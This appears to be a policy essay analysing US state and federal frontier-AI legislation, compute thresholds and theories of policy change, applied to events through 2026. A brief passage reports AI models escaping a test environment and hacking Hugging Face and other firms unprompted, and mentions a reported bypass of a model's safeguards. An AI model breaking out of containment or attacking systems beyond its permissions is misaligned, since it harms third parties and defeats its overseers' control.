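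Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he argued that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored whether people were using a system for anything risky. But he agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and appointed a group of experts to propose another approach.

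Wiener's second bill, SB 53, drew on the experts' report, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. The law requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, but it sets no standard for the framework. Smaller frontier developers only have to publish basic information about each new model and report serious incidents. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists what Wiener left out, including the shutdown requirement, the duties before training and the annual audits.

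Even SB 53 began as a stronger bill. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) records that legislators responded to opponents' concerns by removing audits that would have started in 2030, lowering the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raising the revenue threshold for the main duties from $100 million to $500 million. This is close to Lindblom's test of agreement, because Anthropic and AI safety groups could support the result for different reasons, although some technology associations still opposed it.

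SB 53 uses the same size threshold as SB 1047, 10²⁶ computing operations, so Newsom's objection to size thresholds can't fully explain why he vetoed SB 1047 and signed SB 53. SB 53's lighter duties probably mattered more.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, while SB 53 was still under debate. The original version banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, but only after legislators agreed to amend it. Hochul complained that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

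New York's amended RAISE Act dropped the ban and cut the penalties by 90%. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* finds that New York and California now require identical frameworks and transparency reports. But New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and created an office in its Department of Financial Services that can write regulations and charges large developers for its running costs.

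Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which brought back outside audits. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not tie the auditor's payment to the result. The developer must also publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. But the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) points out that auditors check each company against its own standards. A company with a weak framework could therefore pass by following it.

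All three enacted laws let developers meet some state duties by following an equivalent federal standard. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*, the state will accept a federal standard only if it requires comparable audits, so companies could not avoid audits by following a weaker one.

| | SB 1047 | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
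| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million in training cost | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2026 | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
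| Who can change the computing threshold | A state agency, from 2027 | The legislature | The legislature | The legislature |
| Takes effect | Vetoed | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits in 2028 |

As of December 2026, only California's law is in force. New York's law and the first parts of the Illinois law, including its whistleblower protections, take effect in January. No developer has yet had to be audited under any of these laws, so there is no evidence on whether the audits work.

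Other states have adopted two features of SB 1047 that California gave up, audits and the 72-hour deadline. They have not adopted its requirement to be able to shut a model down or its ban on releasing unreasonably risky models. Even taken together, the three laws are an incremental adjustment because the company still decides when to release its model.

The copying resembles the spread of the railway gauge, because a legislature that borrows California's definitions saves itself the drafting, and companies can use much of the same paperwork in each state. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three laws have in effect set a national standard, since developers release their models in those states as well as everywhere else. Legislators estimate that the three states make up roughly 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026). But any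 mistake in the shared definitions appears in all three laws, and three legislatures would have to correct it.

### A threshold that would have aged badly

SB 1047 would have covered a model only if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for computing. In January 2025, less than four months after the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that could reason through hard problems about as well as the best available. DeepSeek had reportedly spent less than $6 million on the final training run of R1's base model. Winter and Bullock conclude that the cost threshold would have been more or less obsolete within months of the bill's passage.

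DeepSeek's model would also have fallen below the computing threshold. The company said it trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, using 37 billion of the model's parameters at a time. At six operations per parameter for each token, a common rule of thumb, that comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a thirtieth of the threshold. SB 1047 would have let a state agency reset the computing threshold from 2027, but the agency could not have changed the monetary thresholds, as the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* states. Even if the agency had lowered the computing threshold to 10²⁴, a $6 million model would have stayed exempt.

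Cheaper computing would have opened another gap in the bill's coverage. DeepSeek's figures imply that a training run of 10²⁶ operations cost about $170 million. If prices had then halved, a developer could have passed the computing threshold for $85 million and still had no obligations under the bill. The bill would also have raised its $100 million cost threshold with inflation every year while the cost of training fell.

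R1 showed that a model could come close to the best in the world at a small fraction of the cost that legislators had assumed. It does not show that SB 1047 would have missed a catastrophe, since nobody has shown that R1 could cause one. The bill would still have covered American companies that spent more than $100 million on a model.

The first version of New York's RAISE Act covered some cheaper models. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* explains that it included models made by *knowledge distillation* (training a smaller model on the output of a larger one) if the computing cost more than $5 million. But the provision applied only if the developer had also spent over $100 million in total on training frontier models, and regulators would have needed to establish where the training data came from. New York dropped the clause when it adopted California's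 definitions.

SB 53 has no training-cost test, but its computing threshold would have missed DeepSeek's model too. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) states that smaller companies' models may become dangerous and that the state may then need another law. SB 53 closes one loophole by counting the computing used to refine a model after its initial training. Its revenue threshold leaves another open, because a well-funded laboratory with no revenue could train a frontier model without having to meet the duties of a large developer.

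SB 1047 fits Mahoney and Thelen's definition of drift better than their explanation of it. They expect drift where officials have wide discretion, but the bill's threshold would have gone out of date because officials had none. Jacob Hacker's earlier work on American social policy fits the case better, since he expected drift where a policy is hard to change both through legislation and from within.

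### Who should update the numbers?

Legislatures are slow to update definitions even when they want to. California's SB 53 took almost nine months from introduction to signature, even though the governor had asked for a new bill. The state's Department of Technology must now review the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but it can only recommend changes. If legislators took up its first recommendations straight away, the new definitions would normally take effect in January 2028.

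An agency can propose a new figure, invite comments and adopt it without winning votes in two chambers. Its staff also work on the subject all year, while legislators have to fit it in around other business. Agencies can still be late, so SB 1047 would have kept the old definition in force until the agency adopted a new one.

Suppose that better training methods halve the computing needed for a given ability every eight months. During a delay from January 2026 to January 2028, the requirement would halve three times, so developers could match a model at the threshold with an eighth of the computing. If an agency reset the threshold every year, it would never be more than about 2.8 times too high.

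In exchange for this speed, voters give up some control. They can vote out a legislator who imposes a burdensome rule, but not an agency's staff. Winter and Bullock, who favour letting agencies define frontier models, acknowledge this drawback. They add that giving agencies unsupervised control over questions of great economic and political importance can raise constitutional problems.

Earlier versions of SB 1047 had no minimum cost and used a definition that an agency could update more easily. Winter and Bullock think legislators added the $100 million threshold to assure start-ups that the law would affect only very large businesses. The threshold could reassure them only because no official could change it, but that also meant it would have become outdated. SB 53 at first let the Attorney General adjust who was covered, but legislators removed that power too.

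An agency that can tighten a definition can usually loosen it too. Peterson points out that later governments inherit the procedures their predecessors design, and may use them for other ends. A governor who opposed AI regulation could appoint officials to raise the threshold until the law covered almost nobody, with much less publicity than a repeal.

Winter and Bullock would limit what the legislature delegates and keep the agency answerable to elected officials. For instance, a legislature could let an agency move the computing threshold within a fixed range but reserve the right to block each change, much as the European Parliament and the member states can block the Commission's changes to the AI Act. The legislature would still have to guess at the range, but its guess could be further off before it had to pass a new law.

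Another approach is to put fewer technical details in the law. SB 53 requires large developers to set their own risk thresholds and review their frameworks every year. A company can therefore tighten or loosen its rules for managing risk as quickly as it chooses. If it weakens its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it doesn't need anyone's permission.

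### Can small steps keep up with AI?

Fast progress in AI threatens every condition that muddling through depends on. Feedback may come too late. California's first official summary of safety incidents is due in January 2027, New York's in January 2028 and Illinois's in January 2029, and by then companies may have replaced the models involved. The problem also changes between policy steps. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of unknown software flaws in early 2026, and Winter and Bullock think a developer could probably have legally released a model with similar abilities to the public without warning.

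People are also bad at anticipating exponential growth. Winter and Bullock give the example of the International Energy Agency, which predicted for over a decade that the growth of solar power would level off or fall. The industry instead kept growing by about 25% a year, a rate that doubles its size roughly every three years. Officials who expect the next step to look much like the last will keep underestimating a trend like this.

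Irreversible mistakes are a more serious problem for Lindblom's method. Like the FRONTIER Act, the state laws address incidents that could kill dozens of people. Amending the law after such an incident can't undo the deaths.

The usual reply is that ignorance is an even better argument against large reforms. Lindblom argued that a big step requires predictions beyond what anyone knows, and fast progress makes those predictions worse. Winter and Bullock argue from the history of technology regulation that early attempts to control poorly understood risks often turn out useless or harmful. SB 1047, the most ambitious of the Californian bills, gives this some support because its estimate of training costs proved wrong within months. But even with a wrong threshold, the bill would still have required audits of the largest developers and banned them from releasing unreasonably risky models.

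Poorly informed large reforms plausibly go wrong more often than small ones, but examples like these can't establish that because they leave out large reforms that worked. They also make small steps look safer than they are, because people tend to notice the harm from a bad rule and overlook the harm from a missing one.

In a 1979 follow-up, *Still Muddling, Not Yet Through*, Lindblom also argued that a rapid series of small changes can alter policy faster than a rare big one, because each small change meets less resistance. The states have shown that such a series can move quickly. California, New York and Illinois settled their laws in a little over nine months, and Illinois added audits that California had rejected the year before. Whether weak laws like these lead to strong ones is disputed.

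Small laws can also supply some of the feedback that muddling through needs. Under SB 53, large developers must normally send the state a summary every three months of any assessments they have made of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Officials can learn about some dangers this way before a model reaches the public. Winter and Bullock doubt that state governments can handle detailed reports securely or do much with them, and would prefer that the federal government collect them. Even if a developer promptly reported that a model was dangerous, SB 53 would not give California the power to stop its release.

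## How crises lead to large reforms

The US government gained more power over medicines after a disaster in 1937. That autumn, more than 100 people died after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, an antibacterial drug that its maker had dissolved in a poisonous solvent. Federal law did not require the maker to test the mixture for safety. A bill to tighten drug regulation had been stuck in Congress since 1933, and a stronger version became law in June 1938. It required manufacturers to give the government evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it.

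### Kingdon's three streams

To explain episodes like this, the political scientist John Kingdon described three streams that run through government largely independently of each other in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). In the *problem stream*, people come to see a situation as something the government should fix. In the *policy stream*, specialists develop proposals, often years before anyone in power wants them. The *politics stream* consists of elections, lobbying and shifts in public mood. A *policy window* is a short period in which a problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide. In 1938, the deaths had made the problem obvious, the bill was already five years old, and members of Congress faced angry voters.

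Preparation matters because, as Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) point out, officials often turn to another problem before they have had time to design a solution from scratch. They add that most windows for reform close before anyone can use them. A disaster does not always open a window. *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Signé, 2026) cites Thomas Birkland's finding that a disaster's effect depends on circumstances such as whether the causes and harms are clear and whether organised groups are ready to act.

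Getting a problem onto the agenda is also not enough to produce reform. Nicole Herweg and colleagues divide Kingdon's policy window into two. In the *agenda window*, a problem and a solution come together to produce a proposal. In the *decision window*, supporters must get the proposal past everyone who could veto it.

Kingdon's framework is easy to apply in hindsight, since almost any reform follows some problem, some proposal and some political change. A fair test also has to include times when the problem and the proposals existed but no reform followed.

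### Punctuated equilibrium

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, also political scientists, asked why policy barely changes for years and then changes abruptly, a pattern they called *punctuated equilibrium*. They thought policy stays stable when a small group has a *policy monopoly*, meaning it controls both how people understand an issue and which institutions decide it. The monopoly can break when a new understanding gives another institution a reason to get involved, and its involvement then spreads the new understanding further. For instance, the Commerce Department is the natural agency to handle AI models if officials think of them as commercial software, but intelligence agencies also have a reason to get involved if officials start to see the models as hacking tools.

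The theory also relies on legislators' limited attention. Suppose a programme's budget needs to grow by 3 percentage points a year, but legislators are busy and act only when the gap reaches 30 points. The budget will stay flat for nine years and jump in the tenth, even though the need grew steadily. If legislators acted at 6 points, they would make a 6-point change every two years.

Baumgartner and Jones looked for this pattern in about 60 categories of US federal spending. Baumgartner (2012), in *Discrediting the Status Quo*, reports almost 4,000 annual changes between 1947 and 2008. Most lay between a 5% cut and a 15% increase, but some categories more than doubled in a year. *Explaining Punctuations*, which extends the data to 2009, describes a high central peak, very wide tails and missing "shoulders", meaning that moderate changes were scarcer than a normal distribution, or bell curve,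 would predict. If 4,000 changes followed a normal distribution, about 11 would lie more than three standard deviations from the average, and almost certainly none would lie beyond five. The actual budget changes were regularly many standard deviations from the average.

*A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets* (2009) found this pattern in many Western democracies, not only the United States. When Epp and Baumgartner controlled for several possible statistical artefacts in *How Robust are Distributional Findings of Punctuated Equilibrium in Public Budgets?*, the overall shape of the US distribution changed little.

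Budget data are weaker evidence about causes. Combining steady programmes with erratic ones can produce wide tails even if each programme's changes follow a bell curve. Annual figures also hide slow growth. Federal spending on housing assistance jumped from $7.5 billion to $147 billion in the mid-1970s, which counts as a punctuation. Medicare spending grew by more, from $19 billion in 1967 to almost $500 billion in 2014, but it hardly shows up in the tails because it grew fairly steadily.

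The link to crises is clearest for wars. By Baumgartner's figures, inflation-adjusted federal spending was about $24 per person in the early republic, $100 to $200 after the Civil War, and $300 to $600 after the First World War. Spending fell back after each war but settled well above its old level. But since 1947, individual spending categories have changed suddenly many times without a war on that scale, so crises can't fully explain sudden changes.

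Large changes also get harder as a proposal moves through government. Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues (2009), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective*, compared the United States, Belgium and Denmark and found that institutional friction increased at later stages of policymaking in all three. A crisis can therefore lead to many hearings and bills in Congress long before it produces a law.

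### Three reforms of American security

#### The National Security Act of 1947

Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941 exposed a failure to share and interpret intelligence. William Donovan, who ran the wartime Office of Strategic Services (OSS), proposed a permanent central intelligence service in November 1944. President Roosevelt seemed sympathetic but died in April 1945. The departments of State, War, the Navy and Justice united against Donovan's plan, and President Truman abolished the OSS in September 1945, as Immerman (2011) recounts. Even so, Immerman thinks Pearl Harbor had made some reform almost certain.

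The Army and Navy also fought over how to organize the armed forces. The Army wanted a single military department, while the Navy feared losing its aircraft and the Marines. In 1945, Ferdinand Eberstadt, an investment banker working for the Navy Secretary, proposed coordinating committees instead, including a National Security Council. The 1947 Act drew on both plans, creating the council, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), a separate air force and a Secretary of Defense.

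In practice, the new secretary had few staff and little control over the services, so Congress had to strengthen the position in 1949. The head of the CIA, who was also supposed to coordinate the other intelligence agencies, stayed weak for much longer. By 2001, the agencies together were 50% bigger than in 1947, but Zegart (2007) finds in *Spying Blind* that their nominal leader had gained only slightly more power over them.

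#### Goldwater-Nichols, 1986

In April 1980, eight American servicemen died in Iran during a failed hostage rescue. The mission depended on units from four services that had rarely trained together. In October 1983, a truck bomb killed 241 American servicemen in Beirut, and two days later the services struggled to communicate with each other during the invasion of Grenada.

General David Jones, the country's most senior military officer, had proposed reforms to Congress in early 1982. Staff of the Senate Armed Services Committee published a long study with detailed recommendations in 1985. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger and Navy Secretary John Lehman led the opposition. A scandal over the prices the Pentagon paid for spare parts helped persuade President Reagan to appoint a commission on defence management, which endorsed much of the reform in February 1986. The problem that led to the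 commission was different from the one the reformers were trying to solve, which fits Kingdon's account of separate streams. The Senate passed its bill 95 to 0 in May.

The Goldwater-Nichols Act made the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff the president's main military adviser, where previously the service chiefs had given collective advice. It also gave regional commanders clearer authority over forces from every service, and General Norman Schwarzkopf used that authority in the 1991 Gulf War. Officers now had to serve in a joint post before they could become generals or admirals.

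#### After September 2001

The attacks of September 2001 led to the Patriot Act, which widened surveillance powers and which President Bush signed 45 days later. Reorganising the government took longer. In January 2001, the Hart-Rudman Commission had warned that the country was exceptionally vulnerable to catastrophic terrorism and proposed a homeland security agency. Bush resisted creating a department for months before changing his mind in June 2002, and Congress merged all or part of 22 agencies into the new department that November.

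The most contested reform was to put one person in charge of all the intelligence agencies. In December 2002, the Senate and House Intelligence Committees' *Recommendations of the Final Report* noted that some of the most significant reform proposals since 1947 had not been implemented. The 9/11 Commission called for a director of national intelligence in July 2004, as Lederman explains in *Restructuring the Intelligence Community*, and its members and the victims' families kept lobbying through the autumn. The Pentagon and its allies in the House fought to protect the defence secretary's control over military intelligence. Congress created the director in December 2004 but added a clause protecting the existing legal responsibilities of department heads. The new director had more say over budgets than the head of the CIA used to have, but most of the agencies still belonged to other departments.

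Philip Zelikow, former executive director of the 9/11 Commission, argues in *The Evolution of Intelligence Reform, 2002–2004* (2012) that large organisational change in the United States occurs "in evolutions, not revolutions". The dates support this. The 1947 Act came more than five and a half years after Pearl Harbor, Goldwater-Nichols came almost six and a half years after the failed rescue, and the intelligence reform came more than three years after the 2001 attacks. Kingdon's short window fits the last few months of each episode better than the whole episode.

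### What became of 340 recommendations

All three cases ended in reform, so they cannot show how often warnings and ready proposals fail to produce it. Zegart's study of the decade before September 2001 provides some evidence. She collected a dozen unclassified studies from 1991 to 2001 and traced what happened to their 340 recommendations for the intelligence agencies. Of these, 268 (79%) led to no action. The agencies successfully carried out 35 (10%). The other 37 had either partial effects or effects that she could not establish. Zegart acknowledged in *9/11* (2007), a post for the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, that most of the 35 successes were suggestions to study a problem further.

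The recommendations covered the right subjects. Zegart sorted 287 of the 340 into four groups: personnel and information sharing, cooperation between agencies, setting priorities, and human intelligence. Official inquiries after the attacks identified the same weaknesses, though the earlier reports may have influenced the investigators, so their agreement is not fully independent. Zegart accepts that nobody will know whether better-organised agencies would have prevented the attacks. Counting recommendations also gives a new training course the same weight as a new head of intelligence. Still, the count is strong evidence that good proposals can go unused for a decade while officials openly warn of the danger.

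Zegart blames the habits of organisations, the self-interest of politicians, and a federal structure that makes legislation difficult. In the late 1990s, for example, George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, declared that intelligence officers had to spend time in another agency before they could be promoted to senior ranks. Every agency ignored him, including his own CIA. Goldwater-Nichols had put a similar requirement for military officers into law ten years earlier, and the services could not simply ignore it.

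### The crises of 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from public release because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave selected organisations access so they could repair their systems first. According to the consultancy EY, the Trump administration announced on 5 May that several developers had agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, examine their models before release. President Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May but rejected the draft hours beforehand. BGR says he reportedly did so after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, raised concerns.

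Trump signed a scaled-back version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. Under the order, the NSA's director decides which models the voluntary access period covers. Mythos had made AI look like a security problem, and an intelligence agency gained a central role in AI policy, which is close to what Baumgartner and Jones would predict.

On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees. The department gave no details of its concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, according to Malay Mail's *US bans foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). The company could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department let trusted partners use Mythos again on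 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic restored both models on 1 July. Most of this timeline comes from a letter by five Democratic senators in the Office of Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026).

OpenAI confirmed the restricted launch of GPT-5.6 on 26 June. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that the government vetted the organisations that got access, and that OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

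In July, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the network of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, though nobody had told them to. By the end of September, agents from several AI companies had hacked into other firms. The AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to be able to shut their systems down, reached the House on 23 July, the same day as the FRONTIER Act.

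Public alarm peaked in September. Several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned of existential risks from the companies' products. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of AI capabilities, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk agreed, as WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* reports. Two days later, Trump called the idea that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax".

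On 29 September, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House accord. The companies promised to monitor their models' abilities and alignment, set up an internal team to check the controls, hire an independent auditor, and have an independent board committee make sure problems got fixed. *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (NDTV Profit, 2026) notes that the accord does not specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will use. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) adds that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had previously promised to.

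### Why no statute followed

Several AI proposals were available, but they were rivals with different mechanisms. Besides the two July bills, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had a bill for a federal programme to evaluate AI systems, and they demanded a vote on it in September. Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar were revising a bill they had introduced in 2023. Supporters of Pentagon reform, by contrast, had mostly settled on one design by 1986, and the chairman of the responsible Senate committee was promoting it.

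The people who controlled the decision window did not want a law. House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress should not rush, and the House left in mid-September for a six-week break that ran past the midterm elections. A bill would also have had to survive a filibuster and Trump's veto. Solender (2026) notes in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that crises sometimes bring the parties together, citing the infrastructure, semiconductor and gun laws that followed the pandemic and the attack on the Capitol. But President Biden supported all three, and the Patriot Act moved quickly in 2001 partly because President Bush had asked for it.

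The summer's incidents also had not discredited existing policy for everyone. Baumgartner thinks large change is unlikely unless people come to see the status quo as a failure. The hacks were alarming but did not cause mass casualties. Someone who thought the main danger was losing a race with China could conclude from the same events that developers needed better security and that a new regulator was unnecessary.

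The president could also act alone, because Commerce officials already had export-control powers and signing an executive order requires no votes. The evidence is mixed on whether these measures reduced the pressure on Congress. Opponents of legislation could cite the accord in their arguments, but the June withdrawal led Gillibrand and her colleagues to ask for a clear public framework, because they thought case-by-case restrictions would push customers towards Chinese models.

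AI companies influenced all three streams at once. Signé cites research by Khanal and colleagues that describes large technology companies as "super policy entrepreneurs", able to promote a problem, supply the solution and lobby for it. In September, Amodei helped raise the alarm and then signed an agreement that left the companies in charge of their own controls. But after the June order, Anthropic had said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent "statutory process", according to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), so signing the agreement does not show that Amodei preferred it to a law.

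It is too early to say the window for reform has closed. By early December, about five months had passed since the Hugging Face incident, less than the roughly eight months Congress took to pass the drug law after the 1937 deaths. The midterms have since changed who controls the agenda in both chambers.

### Licensing in practice?

The claim that the June interventions amounted to licensing has support on both the left and the right. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, emphasizes the GPT-5.6 case. After the action against Anthropic, it was unclear whether the government was targeting one company or changing its policy for the whole industry. The restrictions on OpenAI suggested an industry-wide change.

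Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* offers a less flattering explanation, that the administration was punishing Anthropic after a long dispute over military uses of Claude. The OpenAI case counts against this but does not rule it out, because the government ordered Anthropic to act and only asked OpenAI.

The administration describes its approach as cooperation. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* reports that officials contrasted its work "hand-in-hand with American industry" with Biden's top-down approach. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that Trump said at the September meeting that the companies had agreed to regulate themselves and that the Justice Department and the FBI already provided regulation. The June order tells the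 attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to hack computers, but prosecution comes after the damage and is poorly suited to a case like Hugging Face, in which no human told the models to attack.

The law supports the administration in a narrow sense, because the order creates no licence and the June directive applied only to foreigners. The directive also shut out Americans because Anthropic could not quickly distinguish them from foreign users. A company that verified its users' nationality could have kept serving Americans, although it would still have lost its foreign customers and cut off some of its own staff. The government's power to stop a domestic release therefore depends partly on developers' inability to verify nationality, which they could fix.

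"De facto licensing" fairly describes what happened to two companies in June. It is less clear whether the term fits the policy since then, because the framework is still secret and outsiders can't tell whether companies need approval for later releases or what happens if they refuse. A normal licensing system would also have published standards and a right of appeal. The June order expressly creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer cannot use it to hold the government to the 30-day limit.

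### How easily could a later president undo it?

A new president could revoke Order 14409 on the first day, as Trump did with Biden's order, and could ignore the accord without revoking anything. The export-control powers would remain, because they come from Congress. A president could expand or abandon the policy without a vote, by using those powers more often or leaving them unused.

The institutional structure built around the order may outlast the order. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) argues that the voluntary wording hides how significant this structure is, including the NSA's classified benchmarks and the review period. By 2029, the set-up costs and learning that Arthur described could make the review hard to abandon.

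But a president can also close an established organisation that lacks a basis in statute. Roosevelt created the OSS by military order in 1942. By the end of the war it employed thousands of people, and Truman gave it less than two weeks to shut down. Its successor, the CIA, was established by the 1947 Act. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan tried to abolish the CIA after the Cold War, but this required legislation that Congress never passed.

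## What AI legislation can pass the US Congress

Democrats take over both chambers of Congress on 3 January 2027, while President Trump keeps his veto for two more years. As of 1 December, Lau and colleagues counted 56 Democratic seats to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House, which leaves three House seats open. Bills that have not become law by 3 January expire, so the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act and its rivals will have to reintroduce them.

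### The senators who decide

The political scientist George Tsebelis argued that policy gets harder to change as the number of veto players grows and as their preferences move apart. An American bill normally needs the House, the Senate and the president to agree. A chamber agrees only when enough of its members do, so Keith Krehbiel asked in *Pivotal Politics* (1998) whose vote decides the outcome.

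Krehbiel's model, applied to AI, ranks the 100 senators from 1, who wants the strictest regulation, to 100, who wants the least. Each senator votes for whichever option is closer to their own ideal. A bill to tighten regulation gains votes from senator 1 upwards, so it needs senator 60's vote to end a filibuster and senator 67's to override a veto. A bill to loosen regulation gains votes from senator 100 downwards, so it needs senator 41's vote to end a filibuster. If the president opposes tighter rules, Congress therefore cannot move current policy in either direction when it lies between what senators 41 and 67 want. Krehbiel called this range the *gridlock interval*.

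The model also predicts how far a successful bill can move policy. Suppose 0 means no rules for AI and 10 means a ban. Current policy is at 2, most senators want 7, and senator 67 wants 3. Senator 67 prefers anything between 2 and 4 to current policy, so the strictest bill that could survive a veto is just under 4. If senator 67 wanted 2 or less, no bill stricter than current policy could survive a veto.

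A worse starting point makes a larger reform possible. If AI models became more dangerous and the protection from the same voluntary testing fell from 2 to 1, senator 67 would accept anything up to 5. Executive action can have the opposite effect. An accord with AI companies that restored protection to 2 would lower the limit to 4 again, even if nobody in Congress had changed their mind.

### The votes in 2027

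| | Votes needed | Democrats have | Republicans needed | Share of Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate, to end debate | 60 | 56 | 4 | 9% |
| Senate, to override a veto | 67 | 56 | 11 | 25% |
| House, to pass a bill | 218 | 259 | 0 | 0% |
| House, to override a veto | 290 | 259 | 31 | 18% |

These figures assume that every member votes and every Democrat votes yes. Each Democrat who defects adds one to the number of Republicans needed. Wiblin notes that Democrats won Senate seats in Mississippi, South Carolina and Kansas, and the new senators from those states may be more cautious than their colleagues. If three Democrats voted no, an override would need 14 Republican senators, almost a third of the total. In the House, the shortfall would drop from 31 to 28 if Democrats won all three open seats.

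Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting, so absences lower the number of votes needed. If three senators were absent, 65 votes would be enough. Ending a filibuster takes 60 votes however many senators are present.

With the president's support, a bill therefore needs 7 fewer votes in the Senate and 72 fewer in the House. Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get 60 votes in the Senate, since Republicans such as Josh Hawley and John Kennedy have already pushed for action, but expects 67 to be very hard to reach at today's level of concern.

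### What the model leaves out

Krehbiel's model leaves out party leaders, who decide which bills get a vote. In September, 107 House Democrats asked Speaker Johnson to cancel the recess and vote on AI safeguards, but the House went into recess anyway. A majority of members can force a vote by signing a discharge petition, but few members of the Speaker's party will sign one. Democratic leaders will control the schedule from January, and could bring AI bills to the floor or hold back a bill that divided their party.

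Party loyalty also makes a veto override harder than the model implies. A Republican senator may prefer a bill to current policy but still not want to vote publicly to override a Republican president.

The model also simplifies by using a single scale, from strict to lenient. AI bills must also settle whether to *preempt*, or override, state laws on the same subject. A senator who dislikes compulsory audits might accept them in exchange for a single national rule. The same trade could lose the vote of a senator who likes audits and wants states to be free to go further. Bargaining can therefore create majorities that the model doesn't predict, or break up ones that it does.

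Some bills can also pass through special procedures. Senators cannot filibuster a budget reconciliation bill, which deals with taxes and spending. In 2025, Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into one, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts. Democrats will also be able to use reconciliation in 2027, but Senate rules keep out provisions that have little to do with the budget, and the president could still veto the bill.

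### One draft becomes many bills

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It combined safety rules for frontier developers with research funding, cybersecurity, teacher training and workforce programmes. It would also have preempted state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

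As a single bill, the draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees, any of which could have delayed it. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the sponsors split the draft into 11 bills and sent each to the committee responsible for its subject. The rules on catastrophic risk became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act.

Saxena also reports that 11 bills cleared the House Science Committee in July. But the official record from House Science Committee Republicans lists ten AI bills, and *Rep. Foushee-led Generative AI Labeling, Frontier AI Safety, and Data Center Measures* (2026), from Rep. Valerie Foushee's office, dates the session to 25 June. An eleventh may have followed at a later meeting. At least one of the ten, the NSF AI Education Act of 2025, predates the June draft, so they are not all pieces of it. No bill in the package had reached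 the House floor by mid-September.

Eight of the ten bills passed the committee unanimously, and the other two had one vote against. The bills would, for example, fund research and training or have the government's standards institute write voluntary guidance. None of them, as the committee describes them, would require AI developers to do anything.

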